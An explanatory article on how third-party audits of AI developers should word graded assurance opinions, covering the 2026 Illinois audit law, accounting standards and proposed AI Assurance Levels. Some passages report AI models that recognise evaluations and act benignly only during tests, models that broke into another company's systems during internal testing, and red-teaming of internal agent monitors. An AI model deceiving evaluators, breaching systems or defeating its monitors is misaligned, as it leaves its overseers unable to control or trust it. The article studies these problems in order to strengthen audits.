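# Graded assurance opinions for third-party audits of AI systems

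## What an audit opinion is and why AI audits now need one

In an AI audit, someone outside the company examines whether an AI system or its developer meets a stated standard. The auditor then writes a conclusion for people who took no part in the work, such as a regulator, a customer or an insurer. Accountants call a formal conclusion like this an assurance opinion. Financial auditors have long worded their opinions in a few standard forms, so a banker who reads one knows roughly how much work the auditor did and what the auditor found. Auditors of AI developers have no agreed forms. That mattered little while the audits were rare and voluntary. In 2026 Illinois made them compulsory for the largest developers, and California, Virginia and the White House each took steps towards outside auditing, so more people will soon have to act on these opinions.

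### The parts of an audit

Northfield, an imaginary developer of large models, has published a safety framework. In it, the company promises to test every new model before release for its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that scores above a set threshold. It also promises that nobody will get access to its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) without a manager's sign-off. Northfield hires an auditor to report on whether it kept these promises during 2028.

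The audit involves three parties. Northfield is responsible for the conduct under audit, and the auditor examines that conduct. The intended users, here the state attorney general and the companies that build products on Northfield's models, will rely on the result without being able to check it. An audit differs from consulting because it has these users. A consultant's client can call to ask what a sentence meant, but an attorney general who receives a forty-page report must rely mostly on its wording.

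The subject matter is what the auditor examines, here Northfield's testing, release decisions and handling of the weights over one year. The auditor measures it against criteria, which are the promises in the framework and any duties the law adds. Criteria need to be specific enough that two competent auditors with the same facts would mostly agree, as they would on "tests every model before release" but not on "takes safety seriously." The auditor might gather evidence by comparing test report dates with release dates, pulling access records, interviewing staff and rerunning a few of the tests.

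Auditors call a problem material when it is serious enough to change a reader's decision. Suppose Northfield filed one test report two days late and released one of its five models without testing it. The untested release would probably change a reader's decision, but the late filing would not. Auditors try to set the threshold for materiality before they start, because an auditor who sets it afterwards can be tempted to set it just high enough to exclude the problems they found.

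The opinion is only the auditor's conclusion about whether that subject matter met those criteria during that period. An opinion that Northfield kept its promises does not mean that its models are safe, because the promises may have been weak.

### Evaluations, red-team reports and certificates

Public discussion groups several kinds of outside scrutiny together, even though their results support different decisions. For example, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) uses "third-party assessment" as an umbrella term for closely related practices in which outsiders assess, evaluate, audit or verify AI systems.

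A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as answer 62% of a set of virology questions correctly. Turning that measurement into a judgement requires a criterion, such as a rule that no model scoring above 50% may go on sale without extra safeguards. A red-team report describes what happened when skilled people tried to make the system misbehave. It can prove that a weakness exists, but if the team found none, the reader still has to ask how hard and how long they tried. The report also need not contain any conclusion about the system as a whole. An auditor can use both evaluations and red-team reports as evidence, within limits. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure remain "notoriously difficult" to build. An audit opinion based on a poor measurement will be weak too.

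A certificate is closer to an opinion because it also rests on criteria. But a certificate is a status that a company holds or lacks, usually for a fixed term, and customers who see the badge rarely see the reasoning. An opinion is written out, so it can include reservations. A company can have both, as in the joint offering that Desai (2026) describes in *Schellman CEO*, from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, the organisation behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents. The offering pairs AIUC-1 certification, which includes quarterly technical retests, with a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over matters such as security.

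Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules, but her main worry is sound. An evaluator may agree to a narrow scope, do honest work within it and issue a favourable report that customers may take as an endorsement of the whole system. In the Northfield case, an auditor who examined only the access records could truthfully report no problems in a year when the company released an untested model.

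### How sure the auditor is, and what the auditor found

Every opinion includes a level of assurance and a verdict. The level of assurance expresses the auditor's confidence, based on how much work the auditor did and how far that work supports any conclusion. The verdict is whether Northfield met the criteria.

The level of assurance matters because auditors can report the same finding after doing very different amounts of testing. Suppose Northfield granted 200 requests for access to its weights during the year, and skipped the manager's sign-off on ten of them. An auditor who checks ten requests at random has about a 59% chance of seeing no violation, while one who checks sixty has less than a 3% chance. Both could write "we found no unauthorised access" in good faith, but readers should trust that statement far more if the auditor checked sixty requests.

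Accountants show this difference in how they word their conclusions. After extensive work, they give reasonable assurance, which means high but not absolute confidence, and state the conclusion positively, for example that the company complied. After lighter work, they give limited assurance and state the conclusion negatively, for example that nothing came to their attention to suggest that the company did not comply. Either level of assurance can accompany a favorable or unfavorable conclusion.

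| | Northfield met the criteria | Northfield did not meet them |
|---|---|---|
| Higher assurance | After six months with full access to records, the auditor concludes that Northfield tested every model before release. | After the same six months, the auditor concludes that Northfield released a model untested. |
| Lower assurance | After two weeks of reading documents, the auditor reports that nothing suggested an untested release. | After the same two weeks, the auditor reports documents that point to an untested release. |

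Readers can easily misread a high-assurance adverse opinion or a low-assurance favorable one. "High assurance" describes the strength of the auditor's work, not the developer's performance, so a high-assurance adverse finding should seriously concern an attorney general. A clean report from a two-week audit should mainly prompt readers to ask whether someone needs to look harder. Combining the verdict and the assurance level into a single grade requires deciding whether weakly supported good news ranks above or below strongly supported bad news, and readers can't tell from the grade which of the two the auditor reported.

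Existing schemes tend to grade either the auditor's confidence or the verdict, but not both. Researchers have proposed four AI Assurance Levels that grade how sure the auditor is in audits of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. The four standard opinions in financial auditing (unmodified, qualified, adverse and disclaimer) mostly give a verdict, although a disclaimer means the auditor could not reach one.

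### The Illinois Act

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Illinois is the first state to require third-party audits of AI models. California and New York already had similar laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, but neither law requires audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

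The duty applies to a "large frontier developer", a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, the developer must hire an independent third-party auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, though the developer may require on-site review and restrict note-taking and copying.

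The auditor's report must contain:

- a description of whether the developer "has substantially complied" with the relevant section of the Act;
- any material deviations, with an explanation of each and its rationale, and recommendations for improvement;
- a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the rules;
- the audit's methods, the kind of information reviewed, the people involved and any conflicts of interest;
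- the lead auditor's signature, "certifying the results of the audit".

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary of the findings, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general.

The enacted text gives audits a good deal of structure, but it names no categories of opinion and no level of assurance. The Act defines fifteen terms, but not "audit", "substantially complied" or "material deviation", and no agency has the task of writing a standard form of report.

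One auditor could write that Northfield substantially complied, and list its release of an untested model as a material deviation. Another could treat the same release as proof that Northfield did not substantially comply. The statute makes compliance and deviations separate items and does not connect them, although Levi and colleagues summarise it as though deviations come into the report only when the developer has failed to comply. Both auditors would therefore have met the statute's requirements. Financial auditors face roughly the same choice between a qualified and an adverse opinion, and their profession has rules for making it.

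The Act hints at the level of assurance an audit must provide but doesn't settle it. The auditor must describe "whether" the developer complied and then certify the result, which seems to require a positive statement rather than the "nothing came to our attention" form. Auditors must also work in a way "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are the rules for auditing financial statements, which require reasonable assurance and supply the standard opinions. A court or an auditor could read the phrase as applying those requirements to AI audits. They could equally read it as a general instruction to work professionally, since the rules concern company accounts and "best practices" for auditing AI safety hardly exist yet. Until this is settled, a two-week document review and a six-month investigation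 could both end in the words "substantially complied". A specialist could tell them apart by reading the section on methods, but many other readers will probably see only the summary, which the developer writes.

AI auditors are likely to come from different professions, which makes them more likely to report their conclusions in different ways. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) predicts a small pool of qualified candidates, because financial auditors and compliance consultants may lack expertise in AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience. Accountants would bring the standard opinions used in financial audits, while researchers are more used to reporting results and caveats and have no tradition of signing a verdict.

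The audit is limited to Section 10 of the Act, although Latham & Watkins describe it as an audit of compliance with the whole Act. Section 10 contains the rules on the safety framework, the reports that accompany new models, the audit itself and misleading statements about risk, which it bans. The audit does not cover the duty to report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours or the protections for whistleblowers, which are in other sections. Even within Section 10, the developer sets many of the criteria. The Act requires the company to describe its approach to ten topics in the framework, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of model weights, and then to follow what it wrote. A company that promises less can therefore earn a clean report more easily.

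The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Violations include skipping the audit and breaking one's own framework, but an unfavourable conclusion does not itself incur a fine. A frank account of a material deviation may still give the state initial evidence for a case, so developers have a reason to care how the auditor words it.

### California, Virginia and the federal government

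California, by contrast, first addressed who may audit. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September. Senate Bill 813 sets criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", outside bodies that assess AI systems. Assembly Bill 1405 orders a state registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from performing covered audits from that date. A covered audit is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The office of State Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls the bill's framework voluntary, and neither bill imposes a yearly audit like the one Illinois requires.

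The form of an auditor's conclusion in California will depend on standards and procedures that have not yet been set. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups that will set them for the verification organisations, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An earlier version of the bill was closer to a graded scheme. A committee analysis from the California State Assembly describes a planned commission that would have written two sets of standards, a minimum set for compliance with the law and an advanced set for systems that substantially exceed it. Those tiers would have graded the audited system, but a tier alone would not have conveyed how confident the auditor was in assigning it.

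Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 instructs a legislative commission on technology and science to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend legislation. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that favours such laws, expects a licensing bill to reach legislators in early 2027. Any rule on the form of auditors' conclusions would have to come in that bill or later.

The main federal development is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers: internal controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and a committee of independent directors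 that receives the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies had already adopted or promised some of these measures.

Under the accord, the external reviewer assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so it could have even more control over the criteria than in Illinois. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" also lets a company choose between an opinion and a set of test results. Desai objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, and that two developers could meet the same commitment with reviews of very different rigour. It is also unclear whether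 outsiders would see the conclusion. As quoted in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord promises confidence to customers and the public, but it names only the board committee as a reader of the external reviewer's reports.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June, has a section on "independent verification organization audits and assessments". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes the draft as bipartisan and attributes it to Representatives Obernolte and Trahan. Such a federal law could displace much of the Illinois scheme, because the Illinois Act lets a developer comply through a designated federal law if, among other conditions, that law requires audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's own. Illinois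 officials would have to judge that equivalence even though their own statute specifies no level of assurance to compare against.

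## Levels of assurance and the work behind them

The Illinois Act requires the auditor to reach a conclusion but doesn't specify how much work must support it. Accountants have a standard for this, ISAE 3000, written by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It covers assurance on almost anything other than past financial accounts. Its examples include compliance with a law, which is close to what the Act requires of AI auditors. National bodies publish their own editions, such as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022).

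### Limited and reasonable assurance

ISAE 3000 distinguishes reasonable from limited assurance by the engagement risk that remains when the auditor stops work. Engagement risk is the risk that the auditor reaches an inappropriate conclusion about something that has a material problem. For reasonable assurance, the auditor reduces this risk to "an acceptably low level". For limited assurance, the auditor may accept a higher risk, as long as the work still raises users' confidence to a degree that is "clearly more than inconsequential".

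According to the standard's guidance, auditors cannot ordinarily quantify either level of assurance, and limited assurance can fall anywhere from just above that minimum to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited-assurance reports can therefore have the same wording even when the auditors did very different amounts of work. For this reason, the auditor must summarise the procedures in the report and state that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable-assurance engagement would have given.

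At Northfield, an auditor giving limited assurance would identify the areas where a material problem is likely and focus the work there. The auditor could rely heavily on interviews and broad comparisons, such as whether the number of test reports roughly matches the number of releases each quarter. For reasonable assurance, the auditor must assess the risks as well as identify them, examine the design of the relevant internal controls, and confirm, with evidence beyond the responsible staff's answers, that Northfield put those controls into practice. An auditor who plans to rely on the manager's sign-off for access to the weights must also test whether the sign-off worked during the year.

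*Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*, from the English chartered accountants' institute (ICAEW), explains that auditors use the same materiality threshold at both levels but take smaller samples and run narrower tests for limited assurance. An untested release matters as much in a two-week audit as in a six-month one, but the two-week auditor is more likely to miss it.

If something leads auditors giving limited assurance to believe there may be a material problem, ISAE 3000 requires them to do further work until they can either dismiss or confirm it. An unfavourable conclusion from a limited-assurance audit will therefore often have more work behind it than a favourable one.

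ISAE 3000 requires positive wording for reasonable assurance and negative wording ("nothing came to our attention") for limited assurance. Both cover only material problems, and the negative wording must also refer to the procedures performed and the evidence obtained.

The IAASB kept both levels in its newer standard for sustainability reports, *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2024). *ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from the Kenyan accountants' institute ICPAK, describes the same pairing of lighter work with a negative conclusion and heavier work with a positive one. The newer standard is more specific about the work. Auditors giving limited assurance assess risk for each disclosure, while those giving reasonable assurance assess it for each assertion within a disclosure, according to the IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025).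 For a company's carbon emissions, the first auditor would consider how likely the published figure is to be wrong. The second would consider separately whether it covers every site, belongs to the right year and uses correct measurements. According to XRB, New Zealand's standard-setter for company reporting, the IAASB also requires only auditors giving reasonable assurance to consider testing every material disclosure directly, whatever its assessed risk.

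IAF (2023), an international association of accreditation bodies, objected that the draft of ISSA 5000 did not standardise the activities for each level or the length of an engagement, so time and cost would vary between practitioners. Accountants accept this variation because they define a level by its result, an acceptable risk, and let the auditor judge how to reach it. This approach works best where auditors share training and habits, which AI auditors do not yet.

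Under ISAE 3000, users also need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would have worse consequences, and in some cases only reasonable assurance is high enough to be meaningful to them. An audit of safeguards against biological weapons seems likely to be one of those cases.

### The audit risk model

Financial auditors often plan their work with a simple formula for the risk of missing a material problem:

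audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material problem would arise without any controls. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests then miss it. ISAE 3000 describes the same three components, though it does not multiply them. The auditor can directly change only detection risk, by doing more or better tests.

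Suppose Northfield's auditor wants an audit risk of no more than 5%. The auditor puts inherent risk at 0.8 because commercial pressure to release models quickly is strong, and control risk at 0.5 because the company's controls look mediocre. The chance that a material problem exists and has survived the controls is 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. Detection risk can then be at most 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or 12.5%, so the audit must catch at least seven in eight of the problems that get past Northfield's controls.

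The auditor can use the allowed detection risk of 12.5% to set a sample size for the access records. Northfield granted 200 requests for access to its weights. If ten missing sign-offs would be material, the auditor would need to check 37 requests at random to bring the chance of finding none of the ten below 12.5%. If the controls were worthless, with a control risk of 1, the allowed detection risk would halve to 6.25% and the auditor would need a larger sample.

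The 5% is the chance, judged before the audit, that a problem exists and everyone misses it. The chance that a clean opinion is wrong is somewhat higher. In this example, 60% of such audits would have no problem to find, and in another 5% the auditor would miss one, so 65% would end in a clean opinion if the auditor never raised a false alarm. About one in thirteen of those clean opinions would be wrong (5 ÷ 65, or 7.7%).

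ISAE 3000 treats the consideration of these risks as a matter of professional judgement rather than precise measurement. For AI developers there is probably no alternative, because nobody has records from enough similar companies to count how often a release goes untested. If Northfield's true control risk were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same audit would carry a risk of 9%, and the auditor could not detect the error from the calculation. The first two factors can also be hard to judge separately, because the managers under pressure to skip a test may be the same people who approve exceptions to the rule.

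Control risk may also be a less useful idea when an engagement concerns the effectiveness of a control, according to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text, and much of an AI audit does. Northfield promised to have a sign-off rule and follow it, so a failure of that control is itself a breach of the promise. The model still helps auditors plan more testing where controls are weak, but an auditor who printed "5% audit risk" in a public report would be claiming a precision that the method does not have.

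### What a run of clean tests can support

An auditor can estimate detection risk on a firmer basis by running many similar tests. Suppose the auditor sends a Northfield model 300 requests for help with a biological weapon, and the model refuses all of them. If the model's true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians set this chance to 5% and solve for *p* to find the highest failure rate compatible with the result. The answer is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

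If a model passes 300 tests without a failure, an auditor can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%, because a model that failed 1% of the time would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure, and one failure in 300 raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

Even a valid bound of 1% may not be very reassuring. If a model with a failure rate just under 1% answered a million such requests a day, it would fail almost 10,000 times a day. Someone who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

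The bound also applies only to the kind of request the auditor sampled. If the 300 requests were thirty rewordings of each of ten ideas, and the model treated all the rewordings of an idea alike, the auditor would in effect have run only ten tests, and the bound would be about 26%. The bound also may not hold if the company deploys a version of the system with different filters, instructions or tools from the one the auditor tested.

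People who misuse a model do not choose requests at random either. They keep whatever works and share it. If one request in 10,000 gets past the safeguards and somebody posts it online, the failure rate for everyone who copies it could approach 100%. Expert red-teamers can imitate this search, and if they fail to break the system, that is useful evidence. How strong it is depends on their skill and how much time they had, and the 3/*n* bound no longer applies.

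Models that recognise tests cause a deeper problem. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deceptive behaviour, warns that a model that can deceive and can recognise an evaluation could appear benign during it and act differently once deployed. For such a model, 300,000 clean tests would support only a statement about its behaviour in tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, adds that outside evaluators lack the time and access to test rigorously for this problem.

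The timing of tests also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final version of a model, shortly before release, could not have caught a recent incident in which OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in happened much earlier, during OpenAI's internal testing. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it hopes to work inside developers as an evaluator, but the sequence of events supports it, since more tests of the final version would still have come too late.

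### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), proposed in January 2026, are intended to show readers which kinds of error an auditor still can't rule out. The scheme sets out the length, access and methods of the audit at each level.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Can detect | Can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of one system; some internal documents; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in the documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | Available now |
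| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper system access; training and testing logs; decision records; staff across several teams | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken promises in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, including their internals; authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
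| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The researchers assumed that significant investment would begin soon when they set dates for the top two levels. They judged AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time of writing. They estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and either of the higher levels several million dollars a year, but they called these estimates highly uncertain. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

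Each higher level of assurance calls for more time and access because an auditor's conclusions about one part of a company may not hold for the whole company. The auditor might examine a well-guarded public model while staff use a riskier one internally. The company might change a safety filter the week after the audit. Components that are safe on their own can become unsafe when combined, and thieves could steal the model weights through a research server even if the public service is secure. An auditor who sees more of the company for longer can rule out more of these errors.

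The levels also differ in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At AAL-2, the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence but assumes the samples are representative and nobody is actively deceiving the audit team. At AAL-3, auditors look for deception but still assume that their monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms-control treaties, where inspectors must expect a capable government to cheat.

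The researchers' sample conclusions show how the wording changes between levels, though each concerns a different claim. At AAL-1, the auditor reports that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor has reproduced the company's capability tests and confirms that the company followed its release procedure for one deployment. At AAL-3, the auditor reports continuous visibility into all major training runs, with computing records that rule out undisclosed runs above an agreed size. At AAL-4, the auditor uses hardware checks and cryptographic logs to confirm that the company kept to agreed limits on fine-tuning for dangerous abilities, even allowing for attempts at evasion.

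The levels are easier to compare on a single claim, such as Northfield's promise to test every model before release. An AAL-1 auditor could say that nothing in the documents supplied for the audited system suggested an untested release. An AAL-2 auditor could say that test logs and release records matched for the models examined. An AAL-3 auditor, having watched the releases, could say that every major model was tested first. At AAL-4, that conclusion should hold even if Northfield had tried to hide an untested release.

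AAL-1 corresponds fairly well to limited assurance. AAL-2 looks closest to reasonable assurance, because the auditor gathers direct evidence and can state a positive conclusion. The match is less clear, though, because financial auditors who give reasonable assurance must also consider fraud, while an AAL-2 audit largely assumes there is none. If a court read the Illinois Act as requiring reasonable assurance, an AAL-2 audit might not be enough. An AAL-3 audit would need a different payment arrangement, since the researchers want someone other than the company to pay the auditor at that level, and in Illinois the developer hires the auditor.

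### Pilots since January 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carried out an early review of an Anthropic risk report, which the researchers counted among the first AAL-1 audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two deeper engagements that soon followed, in which outside evaluators had access closer to that of employees.

In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks trying to defeat some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company had not known about. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to hand much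 of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

Neither engagement fits a single level. Both lasted no longer than an AAL-1 audit, and the OpenAI investigation was much shorter than the scheme's expected length for one. But the evaluators saw live internal systems or incident records that an AAL-1 auditor would not normally see. Both engagements had a narrow scope, while AAL-2 also covers the company's wider practices.

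The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's has promised an ongoing arrangement. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. They would start with the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on those agents, and model alignment. Such an assessment could last as long as an AAL-3 audit and still provide little information about, for instance, the physical security of the weights. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that his new think tank plans pilot audits of its own but does not intend to become the regular auditor.

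The levels seem to have changed little. In October, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still described four levels, from limited to very high assurance, with deep access over at least several months at AAL-2 and above.

### Access, duration and confidence

The pilots expose a weakness in the scheme, which treats duration, access and confidence as if they rise together. An auditor can have excellent access for a week or poor access for a year. Charnock and colleagues treat the length of an assessment and how the auditor gathers information as separate design choices. A reader who learns only that an audit was "AAL-2" would not know which requirement the auditor had interpreted loosely to claim the level, or which ones it had exceeded.

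Access doesn't make the conclusion right, either, a point Brookings makes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). In the OpenAI investigation, for example, being on site gave the evaluators far more material than they could read, and they had to rely on tools they could not fully trust. An auditor may also have every log and choose the wrong ones, or have full access to a model's weights and run a poor test. The scheme specifies what goes into an audit, but nobody has yet had enough audits to measure whether conclusions at AAL-3 prove right more often than those at AAL-1.

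The researchers anticipated some of this. They called their levels preliminary sketches that need more rigorous specification, and suggested checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. They also proposed having a second auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. Both checks would help, although two auditors who miss the same problem would reach the same wrong conclusion.

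*Comprehension Audits* raises a different objection, that none of the existing proposals would audit what the people involved understand. An auditor at Northfield could confirm that a manager signed off on every release without learning whether the manager understood the test results. As AI systems do more of a developer's research, giving auditors more access to records might turn up more signatures without much more evidence of oversight.

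Assurance levels defined by access and duration are easier to verify than the accountants' levels, which depend on engagement risk. A regulator can check whether an audit lasted six months and whether the auditor saw the release logs, but can't observe whether engagement risk was acceptably low. AI auditors have no shared tradition, so minimum requirements for access and duration would at least stop a two-week document review from passing as a thorough audit. These requirements work better as conditions for claiming a level than as proof of the confidence it implies.

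One label for the whole audit is also too coarse. A short audit can establish a breach with little doubt, for example by finding a test report dated a month after the release. An equally short audit that found no breach would only weakly support the claim that none occurred anywhere. The researchers accept that an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor, but most of their examples are of favourable conclusions, because they expect companies to fix problems before publication.

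Under ISAE 3000, an auditor whose audit covers several aspects of a subject may give a separate conclusion on each, at different levels of assurance. Northfield's auditor could give reasonable assurance on the access sign-offs, after testing a good sample of the 200 requests, and limited assurance on the company's measurements of dangerous abilities, because models may recognise the tests. Each conclusion would state the period covered, the auditor's access and the main assumption behind it, such as that Northfield supplied complete logs.

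That is more informative than a single AAL, and it avoids the confusion in some other AI schemes, which rate the auditor's evidence and the system itself on the same scale. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), for example, proposes an "assurance rating" from 1 to 4 in which 1 means the auditor had inadequate access and 2 means the auditor had adequate access and found the system below basic industry expectations.

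## Clean, qualified, adverse and withheld opinions

Financial auditors distinguish bad results from missing evidence when they choose an opinion. They ask whether they found a problem or could not get enough evidence to know, and then how much of the company's accounts the problem could affect. The international rules are in the IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* (ISA 705). The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of American public companies, has similar rules in *AS 3105*.

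### The ISA 705 decision table

An auditor who gets enough evidence and finds no material problem gives an unmodified opinion. In all other cases, the auditor uses this table:

| | Material but not pervasive | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The accounts contain a misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

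A misstatement is a difference between what the company reported and what the accounting rules require. Its effects are pervasive if they spread beyond specific parts of the accounts, or if they are limited to one part that makes up a substantial proportion of the accounts. A faulty disclosure is also pervasive if it is fundamental to readers' understanding. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), the Irish edition for financial periods starting on or after 15 December 2026, keeps the table and this definition.

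The specimen reports in ISA 705 show which problems lead to which opinion. A company that values its inventories by the wrong method gets a qualified opinion. A group that leaves a whole subsidiary out of its accounts gets an adverse opinion, because the omission changes many figures. An auditor who cannot see the records of a foreign associate gives a qualified opinion, but must disclaim if the missing records concern a joint venture worth over 90% of the group's net assets, because a single item can be pervasive if it is large enough.

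The word "possible" distinguishes the two kinds of qualified opinion. The auditor writes "except for the effects of" a problem the audit found, and "except for the possible effects of" a matter the auditor could not check. Both standards reject "subject to" as too weak. The PCAOB also rejects wording that names the limit on the audit as the exception, because readers need to know what might be wrong with the accounts.

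The American standard has no table but leads to the same set of opinions. It treats pervasiveness as one factor in judging materiality, and calls for an adverse opinion when the accounts "taken as a whole" are not fair. It is also stricter with companies that obstruct the audit. If the client imposes a significant restriction, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. Under ISA 705, the auditor asks management to lift the restriction, tells the board if management refuses, and looks for other evidence. If that fails and the possible effects are pervasive, the auditor withdraws where the law allows, and otherwise disclaims.

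Auditors may not use a disclaimer to avoid giving bad news. An auditor who believes the accounts are materially wrong may not disclaim for that reason under PCAOB rules, and ISA 705 requires an auditor who disclaims to describe any other problem that would have changed the opinion. Auditors also may not soften an adverse opinion or a disclaimer with a clean opinion on one part of the same accounts. If AI auditors followed this last rule, Northfield's auditor could not give an adverse opinion on the whole framework and a clean opinion on the access sign-offs. The auditor could still report the facts about the sign-offs, or give separate conclusions without an overall one.

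### One claim in every cell

Suppose Northfield claims that throughout 2028 the safeguards on all its products blocked serious help with building a biological weapon. It defines this as each product refusing at least 99% of a set of expert-written requests, and staff closing any known way around the safeguards within three days. The auditor sets out to give reasonable assurance on the claim.

| Opinion | Facts | Specimen opinion |
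|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | Every product passed the tests. Staff learned of two bypasses during the year and closed both within three days. | "In our opinion, Northfield's safeguards performed in 2028, in all material respects, as it claimed." |
| Qualified, for a problem found | A filter failed for six weeks on a service for 40 university laboratories, which has its own model and safeguards. All other products passed. | "In our opinion, except for the effects of the filter failure on the laboratory service, Northfield's safeguards performed in 2028 as it claimed." |
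| Qualified, for missing evidence | A disk fault destroyed three months of logs for the laboratory service, and the auditor found no other way to check that period. All other products passed. | "In our opinion, except for the possible effects of any failure of the laboratory service during those three months, Northfield's safeguards performed in 2028 as it claimed." |
| Adverse | A short phrase switched off the safeguards on every product, and staff who knew about it left it working for five months. | "In our opinion, because of the significance of this bypass, Northfield's safeguards did not perform in 2028 as it claimed." |
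| Disclaimer | Northfield withheld the logs for all its products and refused to let the auditor test them. | "We do not express an opinion on Northfield's claim, because we could not obtain enough evidence to support one." |

Small changes in the facts can change the opinion. If the laboratory service shared its filter with Northfield's main chat product, the six-week failure would probably lead to an adverse opinion. An auditor who had already confirmed the bypass on every product should also give an adverse opinion, even if Northfield then withheld its logs.

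A disclaimer is different from limited assurance, because an auditor giving limited assurance still reaches a conclusion.

Auditors could use the same reasoning to connect "substantially complied" and "material deviation" in the Illinois Act. If the model Northfield released untested was small and had few users, the auditor could write that Northfield substantially complied except for that release. If the model ran all of Northfield's products, the auditor could treat the failure as pervasive and conclude that Northfield did not substantially comply.

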